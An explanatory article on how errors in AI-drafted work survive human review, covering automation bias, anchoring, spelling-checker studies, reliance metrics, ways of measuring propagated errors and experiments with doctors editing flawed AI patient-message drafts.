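# Propagation of AI errors into human work products

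## What a propagated error is and how it reaches finished work

People use AI systems to draft letters, write code, read scans and summarise records, and often someone reviews the output before it is used. That review catches some of the system's mistakes. The rest stay in the finished letter or code, under the name of someone who did not make them. Research on how this happens builds on older work about automation in cockpits and control rooms, and on the psychology of judgement.

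The *work product* is the finished code, document, diagnosis or decision that a person is responsible for. A *propagated error* is an error in the AI's output that remains in the work product or that the person adopted into it. A *human-introduced error* is an error in the work product that was not in the AI's output, including one the person makes while editing.

Suppose a man who takes the blood thinner apixaban writes to his doctor through the clinic's website. He would like to take ibuprofen for his sore knee, asks when his next appointment is, and mentions in passing that his stools have been black all week. An AI system drafts a friendly reply. According to the draft, ibuprofen is fine with food and the appointment is on the 14th, although the clinic's calendar has it on the 24th. The draft doesn't mention the stools. The doctor knows that taking ibuprofen with a blood thinner raises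 the risk of bleeding, so she replaces that advice with a recommendation for paracetamol. She writes one gram up to six times a day when she meant four, and sends the message.

The wrong date is a propagated error. So is the failure to mention the stools, since omissions count as errors too, and a competent reply would have addressed this possible sign of internal bleeding. The doctor introduced the dose error herself, although she would not have typed the dose if the draft had been right about ibuprofen. She caught the error in the ibuprofen advice. If she had only softened the advice to "ibuprofen now and then is fine", the error would still count as propagated, despite the new wording. Adoption includes copying the wrong date from an AI summary into a reply the doctor writes herself.

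Real cases fit the definitions above less neatly. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (Do, Mirani and colleagues, 2026), 30 beginners wrote audio description, the spoken narration that describes what is on screen for blind viewers. They worked sometimes from scratch and sometimes from drafts by GPT-4o, a 2024 model. One draft had fritters "with chili sauce", which an editor changed to "can be served with ketchup". The video shows only a red sauce. The chili came from the video's YouTube description, which the system had read and the editor could not see. By the definitions above, the ketchup is human-introduced, and it is probably also an *overcorrection*, a change to correct AI output.

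The definitions don't cover what would have happened without the AI. A doctor working alone might have got the date wrong too. The *survival rate* (the share of the output's errors that remain in the work product) therefore doesn't measure the *net effect* (the number of errors in work done with AI minus the number in the same work done without it).

### From output to release

Once an error is in the output, the doctor has several chances to stop it. But she may skip the passage that contains it, or read the passage without noticing the error. She may also notice it and judge the passage good enough to send. If she decides to fix it, she may repair it badly, or put it off and forget. Until she presses send, she can still discard the whole draft.

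The doctor corrects an error only if she reads the passage (probability *r*), then recognises that the error needs fixing (probability *n*), and then fixes it properly (probability *f*). If she sends the message, the error goes out with probability 1 − *r* × *n* × *f*. At 0.9 for each step, which would be a fairly careful doctor, the result is 1 − 0.729, or about 27%. The figures are invented, but they show how a review that looks respectable at every step can still let through more than a quarter of the errors.

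The audio descriptions that Do and colleagues collected show failures at particular steps. In an origami video, editors corrected the draft's description of a horizontal fold as diagonal, but 12 of 13 missed an instruction to turn the paper 45 degrees when the video shows a turn of 90. In a neuroscience video, the draft placed a hand-drawn circle around the centre of the neuron, when it surrounds the centre of the dendritic section. Two of 15 editors changed the sentence. One deleted the word "center" and the other wrote "center of the yellow body of the neuron", but neither version mentions the dendritic section. A log of edits would show that the faulty sentence had been changed, but not that it was still wrong.

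Omissions reach finished work differently, because there is no incorrect passage for the doctor to notice. To see that the reply leaves out the stools, she has to compare it with the patient's letter or with her own idea of a good reply. Researchers have since put practising doctors in a similar position using *planted errors*, which are errors they deliberately added to the drafts so they could track them.

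### Automation bias

Psychologists were studying a closely related problem in the 1990s, when flight computers had taken over much of the monitoring in cockpits. They named it *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of searching and judging for oneself. It produces *errors of commission*, in which a person follows wrong advice without checking it or despite contrary evidence, and *errors of omission*, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it.

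*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the best-known experiment, and Skitka's *Automation*, the final report to NASA on the research programme, gives the fullest figures. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft. They kept a target centred with a joystick, pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map, and watched gauges for readings in the red. Half also had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told this half that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right. The eight flights included 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

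Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, while students without it missed 0.18. Both groups had the same gauges and the same events, so the difference comes from having the aid. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and 23% of them followed all six. This result has no control group, because students without the aid received no instructions from it.

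Across all 100 events, the students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 on average and those without it to 83.68, so the aid improved the total even though it created new errors. The students with the aid underestimated its reliability, putting it at about 81% when it was 94%. Knowing that the aid was fallible was not enough to make them check the gauges. Those who thought the aid was there to take over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

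In the doctor's case, sending the wrong date is an error of commission, since the right one was in the calendar, and saying nothing about the stools is an error of omission. In the flight experiments, the gauges were on the same screen as the aid, while the doctor has to open another window to check the calendar, and this difference probably matters.

People sometimes follow wrong advice even when the evidence against it is within reach. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, studied engineering students who supervised a simulated life-support system with the help of an automatic diagnosis. In earlier experiments with a similar task, between 21% and 75% of participants had accepted a wrong diagnosis, and most of those had not checked all the readings they needed. The 2012 results suggest that some people look up the contrary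 reading but discount it, while others look it up without taking it in, which the researchers describe as looking but not seeing. Similarly, the doctor may never open the calendar; she may open it, see the 24th and assume that the draft reflects a later change; or she may glance at the 24th and still believe the date is the 14th. A record that she opened the calendar would not show whether she discounted the date, failed to take it in or checked it properly.

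The usual word for all of this is *overreliance*, which means accepting AI output that is wrong. Alberdi et al. (2009) object that the word suggests a single cause, and therefore a single kind of remedy, usually training or a new procedure, whereas errors of omission with alerting systems have several causes. A second experiment in Skitka's report gives the objection some support. Neither adding a second crew member nor displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction made a difference to either type of error. Training that explained automation bias to the students cut errors of commission from 3.84 out of six under the ordinary training to 2.59, but had no effect on errors of omission.

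### Spelling checkers

Both types of error occurred in ordinary office work about twenty years before language models began drafting letters. Dennis Galletta, a professor of information systems at the University of Pittsburgh, and colleagues had 65 students correct a business letter in Microsoft Word, 37 with the spelling and grammar checker on and 28 with it off. The letter contained five errors that the checker flagged, five that it missed (such as "the complete role-out") and five correct passages that it flagged as wrong. The researchers split the students into a stronger and a weaker half by verbal test score and counted the errors in each finished letter.

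With the checker on, both groups did better on the errors it correctly flagged, and the weaker students did as well as the stronger ones. Both groups did far worse on correct passages that it flagged, because they took its advice and introduced errors. The stronger students missed about twice as many of the unflagged errors with the checker on as with it off, and no longer did better than the weaker students. Apparently they had stopped looking for errors in text that wasn't underlined.

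Newspapers reported early results from 33 undergraduates. The Daily Northwestern's *Pitt study fails MS Word grammar spell checker* (2003) says high scorers averaged 5 errors without the checker and 16 with it, while lower scorers averaged 12.3 without it and 17 with it. Two of those averages exceed the 15 places where the letter in the full experiment could contain an error, so they must come from a different count, and the results by type of error are a better guide.

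Language models can show a related weakness when they review work. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, gave models code to audit for security flaws, together with notes from a program that analyses code without running it. When the notes falsely said that a missing safety check was present, the models' detection of real flaws fell by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly lowered their accuracy, because the models tended to check the code. Galletta's students were misled by false alarms as well as by the absence of warnings about real errors. In both experiments, though, an assurance that all was well discouraged reviewers from looking for problems. A draft that does not mention the patient's stools works a little like such an assurance.

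### The draft as an anchor

*Anchoring* is the tendency for a final result to stay too close to where the person began. Unlike automation bias, which concerns the source of advice, it can occur whoever or whatever supplied the starting point. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974. In one demonstration, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% among participants who had seen a 10 and 45% among those who had seen a 65. The number was obviously arbitrary, and paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people adjust away from the starting value but stop too soon. Anchoring is among the most robust and easily replicated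 findings in psychology, according to the textbook chapter *Anchoring effect*.

A draft can influence its editor in many more ways than a number, which can only pull an estimate up or down. The draft supplies the words, the order of the points and the selection of what to mention, and the doctor who edits the reply about the knee will probably keep the knee as its subject. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) contrasts a laboratory instrument, which gives a clinician data to interpret, with an AI system that supplies the interpretation. The paper also describes a pattern of reliance in which the output anchors the clinician's judgement and the clinician settles any disagreement by deferring to it. This account is conceptual, and nobody has measured how common the pattern is.

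The audio-description study provides some direct evidence on wording and omissions, though the numbers are small. The evidence on wording comes from one editor, who added an action that the AI draft of a clip from the film *Tangled* had left out, but kept calling Rapunzel "the woman", as the draft did. The evidence on omissions comes from a cooking video, where both AI drafts left out an on-screen instruction to add half a teaspoon of baking powder. 14 of the 16 people who wrote their description from scratch included the instruction, compared with 5 of the 8 who edited the better draft, which GPT-4o had produced with professional guidelines in its prompt, and 1 of the 6 who edited the poorer draft.

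Anchoring alone does not explain that last figure, since both drafts had the same gap. Do and colleagues point out that the poorer draft needed far more correction, which may have left its editors little attention for what was missing. Editors also changed the structure of the drafts by merging, splitting and moving clips. Still, people who began with a blank page found the baking powder more often than those who began with either draft, and one participant preferred to work without the text to avoid "bias for observation".

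### Fluent text and missing warning signs

A wavy underline, even a mistaken one, shows the writer where to check. Older software also tended to fail visibly. Bad machine translation was often ungrammatical, and bad text recognition left broken words on the page. Readers are used to treating clumsy writing as a sign of careless thinking, and with human authors they are often right.

A language model removes most of these hints. It has learned to continue text plausibly, in grammar and tone as well as content, so "your appointment is on the 14th" reads as smoothly as "your appointment is on the 24th", whichever date is correct. Galletta's experiment included a similar problem. Word flagged "Multiple regression was run", a correct sentence about a statistical method, and suggested "regressions". A user who accepted this suggestion and the next one ended up with "Multiple regressions were run",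 which has a different meaning but no visible sign of the change.

People seem to edit smooth text less. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2025) paid about 300 people, most with some training in computer science, to edit abstracts of research papers until reviewers would accept them. Some got the original human-written abstract and others got a version by GPT-4o. Among editors who did not know the source, those given AI versions changed about 63 fewer characters on average, and Hazra and colleagues link this to how readable the editors found the text. Editors were also more confident in the result when the abstract seemed more readable. Editors with doctorates, however, changed the AI versions more than the human ones. The experiment did not count factual errors, so it cannot show that more of them survived in the AI versions. The smoother abstracts may have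 needed less work.

The audio descriptions bear more directly on that question. Among clips that at least one editor left unchanged, 80% of editors left the median clip unchanged when the drafts were better, compared with 57% when they were poorer. Much of that difference is no doubt justified, since better drafts need less editing. But "turn the paper 45 degrees" reads like a normal instruction, and an editor could find the error only by going back to the video and judging the angle. For the doctor, the equivalent check is opening the calendar. Such a check takes the same time and effort, called its *verification cost*, whether the draft turns out to be right or wrong.

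## Measuring AI errors separately from people's own

Suppose an AI system drafts 100 replies to patients, and the drafts contain 50 errors. The doctors who edit them remove 30 and add 5 of their own, so the finished letters contain 25 errors, 20 of them from the AI. A *control group* of doctors, who write 100 similar letters without drafts, makes 35 errors. Two sums connect these figures:

*Final errors = survival rate × errors in the AI output + human-introduced errors*

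*Net effect = final errors − the control group's errors*

The survival rate is 20 out of 50, or 40%. That gives 0.4 × 50 + 5 = 25 final errors and a net effect of 25 − 35 = −10. The letters have fewer errors with the AI than without it, although four out of five of the remaining errors came from the AI. Someone who only traced the 25 errors to their source would miss the improvement.

Now the clinic switches to a better model, whose 100 drafts contain 10 errors. Six survive, and the doctors again add 5. The survival rate rises from 40% to 60%, while the total number of errors falls from 25 to 11.

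The survival rate could have risen even if the doctors were as careful as before. Perhaps 40 of the original 50 errors were easy to spot and 10 were hard, and the doctors removed 26 of the easy ones and 4 of the hard ones. If the better model makes only the 10 hard errors, equally careful doctors will again remove 4 and leave 6. Doctors may also relax as drafts improve, which would raise the survival rate too. To find out which has happened, researchers have to compare how often people catch the same errors in good and bad drafts.

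The effect of a survival rate on the finished letters also depends on how many errors the drafts contain. With 50 errors in the drafts, a rate of 60% would leave as many errors as in the control group's letters, since 0.6 × 50 + 5 = 35. With 10 errors in the drafts, the finished letters would contain fewer errors than the control group's even if the doctors caught none of them. These sums treat all errors alike, but a missed sign of bleeding matters more than a wrong date, so a real comparison should weight errors by severity.

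### Two senses of "the AI's error"

An error is the AI's *by origin* if it appeared in the AI's output, and *by effect* if the finished work would not have contained it without the AI. People often measure one of these when they mean the other.

The AI introduced the wrong appointment date that the doctor sent to the patient with the sore knee. But if the clinic's calendar is so badly laid out that she would have misread it herself, using the AI made no difference to the result. An error can also start with the doctor. Suppose she confuses him with another patient and tells the system to mention his warfarin, when he takes apixaban, and the draft names warfarin. The error appears in the AI's output and counts as propagated, but she introduced it and would have made it without the AI.

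Her paracetamol error is harder to classify. She made it herself, but it counts as an effect of the AI if the comparison is with a correct draft. If the comparison is with no draft, she would still have had to recommend something for the knee and might have made the same mistake. Researchers therefore have to specify whether "without the AI" means a correct draft or no draft before they can count such errors.

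Epidemiologists have a similar distinction, which Sander Greenland and James Robins introduced in the 1980s. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* defines an *etiologic case* as a sick person for whom the exposure was a cause of the disease, and an *excess case* as one who would not have fallen ill during the study period without it. A worker who develops asthma from a chemical in March, but would have developed it by June anyway, is an etiologic case but not an excess case. According to *Causal models in epidemiology*, the standard methods estimate the excess share and generally understate the etiologic share by an unknown amount. The date the doctor would have misread anyway is like the worker's asthma. The parallel is limited because every excess case is also an etiologic case, whereas the paracetamol error can be the AI's by effect but not by origin.

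A control group has the same limitation as those methods. Comparing total errors with and without AI gives only the net effect, which is the number of errors that AI use caused minus the number it prevented. In the worked example, the net effect is −10 however many of the 25 final errors would have occurred anyway. If all 25 would have, AI use caused none and prevented 10. If 12 would have, it caused 13 and prevented 23. If none would have, it caused 25 and prevented 35.

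*When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025) shows why measuring AI errors separately matters to the people responsible for the work. In its hypothetical radiology example, 200 of 1,000 patients have cancer. Clinicians miss 55 cancers alone and 40 with AI, because the AI leads them to find 25 they would have missed and miss 10 they would have found. The paper assumes that later reviews would identify 80% of the misses due to the AI, since missed cancers prompt investigations, but only 1% of the finds due to it. The hospital would therefore learn of eight patients whom the AI had harmed and probably none whom it had helped.

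Reviewers may also be wrong about which errors the AI caused. Because of *hindsight bias*, people who already know where a tumour is on a scan tend to believe they would have seen it. Lehner and Yeo expect experts to overestimate the number of errors due to AI, both because of this bias and because experts are overconfident about their own accuracy. They cite a malpractice suit, unrelated to AI, in which the plaintiff received more than $800,000 although the defence argued that a radiologist could have read the image correctly only after learning where the cancer was. Asking reviewers "would you have made this mistake?" is therefore a poor way to measure how many errors the AI caused.

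Better data would not entirely solve the problem, because nobody can observe the same person making the same decision both with and without the AI. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) offers a way around this for systems that make users choose from a shortlist of answers. If the list omits the right answer, a person who would have found it alone must get it wrong. The paper assumes that a shorter list never leads a person into error as long as it still includes the right answer. Under this assumption, the harm is the share of cases in which people are right alone but the list omits their answer, which researchers can calculate from the answers people give without the AI. The assumption is plausible but untestable, and the method relies on a restriction that is absent when someone edits an AI-drafted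 letter.

### Answers before and after advice

When a decision has a right answer, researchers can better estimate which errors the AI caused by asking people to answer, showing them the AI's advice and letting them answer again. The first answer stands in for what the person would have decided alone. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) explain in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* that a single answer given with AI support can't show whether the AI influenced the person, because they might have given the same answer without it.

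In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) identified four informative outcomes, all in cases where the person's first answer and the AI's advice differ. The table shows these outcomes and the cases of agreement for 100 invented yes-or-no diagnoses.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 12 | Correct AI reliance |
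| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 18 | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 7 | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 3 | Incorrect AI reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | 50 | Nothing to infer |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Nothing to infer |

*Relative AI reliance* is the share of wrong first answers that people changed when the advice was right, here 12 of 30, or 40%. *Relative self-reliance* is the share of right first answers that people kept when the advice was wrong, here 7 of 10, or 70%. Someone who always knew when to follow the advice would score 100% on both.

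When a person's first answer matches the AI's advice, the final answer doesn't show whether the person relied on the advice. If a doctor says "fracture", the AI says "fracture" and the doctor says "fracture" again, she may have relied on the advice or ignored it, and her answers would be the same either way. The ten shared errors still harm patients, and agreement may have made her more confident or kept her from taking a second look.

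Under the older and simpler definition, overreliance is any acceptance of wrong advice. The advice in the table was wrong 20 times and the final answer matched it 13 times, so overreliance is 65%. However, people gave up a right answer in only 3 of those 13 cases. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used the older definition and ten used that of Schemmer and colleagues. The other two used a third definition, which classifies every combination, including agreement, by whether the AI's influence helped or harmed. Overreliance percentages from different experiments may therefore not be comparable.

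The ratios also need careful reading. Schemmer and colleagues had 199 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and chose the reviews so that half of the AI's advice was wrong. Without explanations of the advice, relative AI reliance was 29.6%, meaning that participants abandoned a wrong answer for right advice 29.6% of the time. Relative self-reliance was 71.9%, meaning that they abandoned a right answer for wrong advice 28.1% of the time. The researchers took the 71.9% as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice, but participants switched about equally often whether the advice was right or wrong, which looks more like a general reluctance to change one's mind. When the system highlighted the words that had influenced its verdict, participants switched to right advice about 39% of the time and to wrong advice about 31% of the time, so they may have been somewhat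 better at telling good advice from bad.

A person's first answer is also an imperfect stand-in for what they would have said without the AI, because advice on earlier cases may already have influenced it. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) had 46 people decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue. They observed that advice on earlier patients could affect people's first answers about later ones.

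### Following too often, or at the wrong times

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the older definition mixes two problems. People may follow the AI too often or too seldom overall, and they may follow it in the wrong cases. These problems call for different remedies. Telling users how accurate the AI is might correct how often they follow it, but they could still be unable to tell which advice is bad.

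Guo and colleagues define the *reliance level* as the probability that a person goes with the AI, given that the person's own answer differs from it:

*γ = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's own answer)*

In the table, people followed the advice in 15 of the 40 disagreements, so γ is 37.5%. Someone with perfect hindsight would have followed it in 30 and got 90 of the 100 diagnoses right. Someone who followed it only 15 times, but always when it was right, would have got 75. The people in the table got 69. They fell 21 short of the 90, 15 because they followed the advice too seldom and 6 because they followed it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues call these *reliance loss* and *discrimination loss*. They divide each by the largest possible gain from combining the two judgements rather than using the better one alone. Here the AI alone would get 80 right, so that gain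 is 10 and the losses are 1.5 and 0.6.

The older measure put overreliance at 65% for these same people, even though they should have followed the AI twice as often as they did. Guo and colleagues cite this kind of contradiction as a reason to replace the measure.

The proper benchmark for real decisions is an ideal decision-maker who makes the best possible use of what is known at the time, since hindsight is too demanding a standard. This ideal performance is hard to calculate when every case is a different text, so Guo and colleagues used an estimate close to hindsight and checked their conclusions against a more cautious estimate that groups similar cases.

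They reanalysed three earlier experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from the American law school admission test with AI advice. Participants did follow the AI too often, as the original researchers had suspected, but nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In an experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their opinions. In the third, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Participants who answered before seeing the advice had a lower reliance loss than those who saw it at once, and a slightly higher discrimination loss. So asking for a first answer seems to change the behaviour that researchers want to measure, and 20 of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees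 and Papangelis asked for one.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a newer experiment, shows why the distinction is useful in practice. Adding explanations to AI advice raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The explanations made people follow the advice more, and the increase did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. When most of the advice is right, following it more often raises the share of appropriate decisions even if people are no better at telling right advice from wrong.

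The framework assumes the person has their own answer and then chooses between it and the AI's. But an editor can write something different from both, as the doctor did with the paracetamol, and editors rarely write a full reply before opening the draft. Research on drafts therefore uses other study designs.

### What each design can identify

The designs differ in which parts of the arithmetic they supply.

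| Design | Survival rate | Human-introduced errors | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Yes, for the planted errors | Only if someone checks the rest of the work | Only with a control group |
| Control group without AI | No | No, only the total | Yes |
| Draft-to-final comparison | Yes, if someone traces each error | Yes, if someone checks each change | No |
| Process log | Yes, if someone identifies the errors | Yes, with the moment of entry | No |

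Researchers who plant errors know how many there are and where to look for them in the finished work, but planted errors may not resemble natural ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review the papers. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Litvak cautions that nobody knows how the planted errors compare with those in real papers. The same caution applies to human reviewers, because the survival rate of conspicuous planted errors could be far lower than that of subtle natural ones.

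Of these designs, only control groups give the net effect, and what they measure depends on the group chosen. Comparing doctors who edit AI drafts with doctors who write without a draft shows whether AI use helps overall. Comparing them with doctors who edit error-free drafts shows how much harm the errors do, including new mistakes that doctors make while repairing them. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) sets out a randomized trial that can directly compare people with and without AI recommendations. The trial can give only upper and lower limits for an AI deciding alone, because none of its cases go to the AI without a human.

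Comparing drafts with final versions lets researchers study natural errors in ordinary work, but someone has to judge each change. *Beyond Human-Only* (2024), a study of edited translations, compared total errors before and after editing because it was difficult to determine automatically whether an editor had corrected a particular error. In the worked example, the totals are 50 errors in the draft and 25 in the final version. Those totals fit 30 errors removed and 5 added, a survival rate of 40%, but they also fit 25 removed and none added, a survival rate of 50%.

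The totals also depend on who counts the errors. *One note in three* (2026) examined medical notes by AI scribes, which turn a recorded consultation into a clinical record. Language models listed suspected errors, and a panel of other models tried to refute them. An early panel upheld 37.3% of its 466 suspected errors. The final panel, with newer models, upheld 10.48% of 5,898. The notes also differed, so the change of panel does not explain the whole drop, but a panel like the early one would evidently have produced a much higher error count. Survival rates share this uncertainty because their denominator is the number of errors in the draft.

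A process log records what the person typed, pasted and deleted, and sometimes what they asked the AI to do. Even when the doctor's finished letter has the same wrong date as the draft, the log can show that she threw the draft away and then misread the calendar herself. It can also show that "warfarin" came from her instruction. Some studies use such logs to record who introduced each error. But a log of work done with AI doesn't show what would have happened without it, so it can identify where an error came from but not what effect using the AI had.

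A single trial could combine the designs by randomly giving doctors a draft with planted errors, a clean draft or no draft, and logging their work. Researchers still could not tell which of an individual doctor's errors she would have made anyway.

### Overcorrections and omissions

A low survival rate for AI errors does not always mean a more accurate letter. A doctor who deletes every draft and writes her own letter removes all the AI's errors but brings back the control group's 35 errors. To detect this, researchers also have to count changes to correct passages.

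Unnecessary edits are common in translation. In *Post-editing quality*, an early pilot study, five students edited machine translations from English into Finnish. Most of their edits were correct, but 34% were unnecessary. An unnecessary edit wastes time, but adds an error only if the new wording is wrong. People also introduce errors through failed repairs and in new sentences they write. Editors can overcorrect and miss errors in the same text. *Correct Me If You Can* (2020) describes editors who changed adequate, fluent translations, and others who fixed obvious faults in a sentence but left a change of meaning that read smoothly, in one case to the name of a piece of software.

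Experiments with planted errors often don't measure what happens to the correct passages. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so a reviewing system could have raised its score by flagging more text. An error-free draft is useful because any harmful change an editor makes to it is an overcorrection.

Omissions are hard to count as well as to notice. Researchers need to list what a competent letter would contain and check the drafts, the finished letters and the control group's letters against that list. Suppose the 100 drafts in the worked example also left out 10 things that patients needed to know, and the doctors supplied 3 of them. The drafts then had 60 errors, of which 27 survived, a rate of 45% instead of 40%. If omissions are harder to catch than wrong statements, leaving them out of the count will usually overstate the share of errors that editors correct.

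Litvak's results suggest that omissions are harder to catch, at least for machines. Together, the systems caught 93 of the 100 planted errors, and the seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. For the notes by AI scribes, though, whether the panel upheld a suspected error depended on how objectively it could check the claim, not on whether the error was an omission. A missing drug dose is easy to confirm against a recording of the consultation, but a reviewer with only the finished note might never think of it.

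### Errors people make without AI

The control group's errors differ from the AI's in kind as well as number, so the kind of error can be a clue to its origin when no draft or log exists. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, classified 234 corrections that the Japanese newspaper Nikkei published from 2020 to 2023. Of the errors, 121 were wrong words, 79 were wrong numbers or units, 30 involved a whole phrase and four were grammatical. The largest subcategory was wrong names of people, places and organisations, with 57 errors.

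Some of the errors seem typical of people. Writers used the Japanese characters for a different word with the same pronunciation (23 cases), got the number of digits wrong, as in "two tons" for 20,000 tons (15), or gave the wrong unit or period, as in "per barrel" for "per gallon" (11). These make up about a fifth of the corrections. Iwamoto and colleagues looked for the same three kinds of error in 620 false answers from two collections used to test language models and found one case.

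The comparison is rough. The newspaper's errors had slipped past professional editors and were later noticed, so they are not a fair sample of the errors in people's first drafts. The models' errors were short answers to questions, and researchers had deliberately induced those in one of the collections. A model can't reliably count the errors either. GPT-5.4, since superseded, scored only 52% at finding artificial errors of these kinds in news articles, on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms.

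Still, writing "thousands of tons" instead of "tons" points towards a human author, much as auditors treat fabricated references as a sign of AI origin. Most errors are less distinctive. The doctor's "six times a day", for example, is a wrong number with the right number of digits, and Iwamoto and colleagues found errors of that kind in both the newspaper and the models' answers.

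## Experiments on editing flawed AI drafts

In a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Biro and colleagues gave 20 practising primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them: a typo in a drug's name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

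*AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (epocrates, 2025) reports that when 20 doctors reviewed four flawed AI drafts of patient messages, between 13 and 15 of them failed to deal with each error. Fifteen missed the error involving ketoacidosis. According to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the average doctor missed about two thirds of the flawed drafts, and only one doctor fixed all four.

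For each flawed draft, seven to nine doctors (35% to 45%) sent it without changing a word. At least 13 left each error in, so four to eight doctors per draft must have edited something else in the reply and still sent the error. A clinic that treated any edited draft as reviewed would have counted these replies as safe.

Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts, 80% said the drafts reduced their mental workload, and 75% said the drafts were safe to use. Only one doctor had sent no errors, so at least 14 of the 15 who called the drafts safe had just sent one with an error. Their opinion is understandable, because 14 of the 18 drafts were fine and a doctor who misses an error has no reason to think less of the system for it.

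Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most drafts were right, but they did not vary the share of flawed drafts to test this. They had no control group either, so nobody knows how many of these doctors would have missed the ketoacidosis if they had seen only the parent's message. The sample is also small. If 13 of 20 doctors miss an error, the true share among similar doctors could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 82%.

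Errors might survive editing more or less often in a clinic than in the simulation. More than a fifth of the drafts had a serious error, which is probably a higher share than doctors see in practice. If people are less watchful when errors are rarer, the simulation understates the problem. But no patient could be harmed in the simulation, and some of the doctors might have read more carefully if one could.

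### Comparing edited drafts with doctors' own replies

*The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024) reports an older experiment, run in 2023. Unlike Biro and colleagues' study, it included a comparison with unaided work, but it did not track individual errors. Six cancer specialists in Boston answered invented questions from cancer patients, first writing their own replies and then editing drafts by GPT-4, a model now long out of date. Each specialist handled 26 cases at both stages.

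The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160. Two other physicians sorted the content of the replies into ten categories, such as education and instructions to come in. The edited drafts differed clearly in content from the doctors' own replies, but not detectably from the unedited drafts. Agreement among the doctors also rose, from a Cohen's kappa of 0.10 in their own replies to 0.52 in the edited drafts, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

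The AI drafts explained more than the doctors' own replies, and Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the research, suggests that doctors kept the explanations because they found them valuable. But the drafts were also less likely to tell patients to come in or to say what the doctor would do next. In 11 of 156 assessments, the doctors thought that an unedited draft posed a risk of severe harm, and in one a risk of death, mostly because it misjudged how urgent the case was. Chen and colleagues conclude that doctors who appear to borrow only the model's wording may also be adopting its assessment of the patient. They did not report how many of the dangerous drafts were still dangerous after editing.

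The doctors did not know who had written the drafts, and they took 31% of them for human work. A belief that the computer knew best therefore can't fully explain why they were drawn towards the drafts. Hazra and colleagues similarly found that people who trusted or used AI more did not edit AI-written research abstracts any differently. Both results fit anchoring better than automation bias.

Drafts have improved since 2023. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 messages without knowing their source. Drafts from Epic, a widely used medical records system, scored 2.95 out of 5, while drafts from the hospital's own system scored 4.27 with GPT-4.1 and 4.39 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The clinicians also expected the hospital system's drafts to need much less editing. The clinicians didn't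 edit the drafts, so the results don't show how many errors would remain after editing.

### Labels that move towards the suggestion

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, used a control group to measure how much AI suggestions influenced people's labelling. They recruited 410 online workers to label excerpts from community conversations. The main experiment used 200 excerpts from New Yorkers talking about COVID-19 and vaccination, and 20 possible labels, such as "not wanting to get the virus". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

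Without suggestions, these majorities chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had proposed. When the workers could see GPT-4's proposals, they chose 81% to 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. With suggestions from Llama 3.1, an open model, the figure was 65%. One label, "basing decisions on data", went from 4 excerpts to 19, enough to change what a researcher would conclude about why people in these neighbourhoods got vaccinated.

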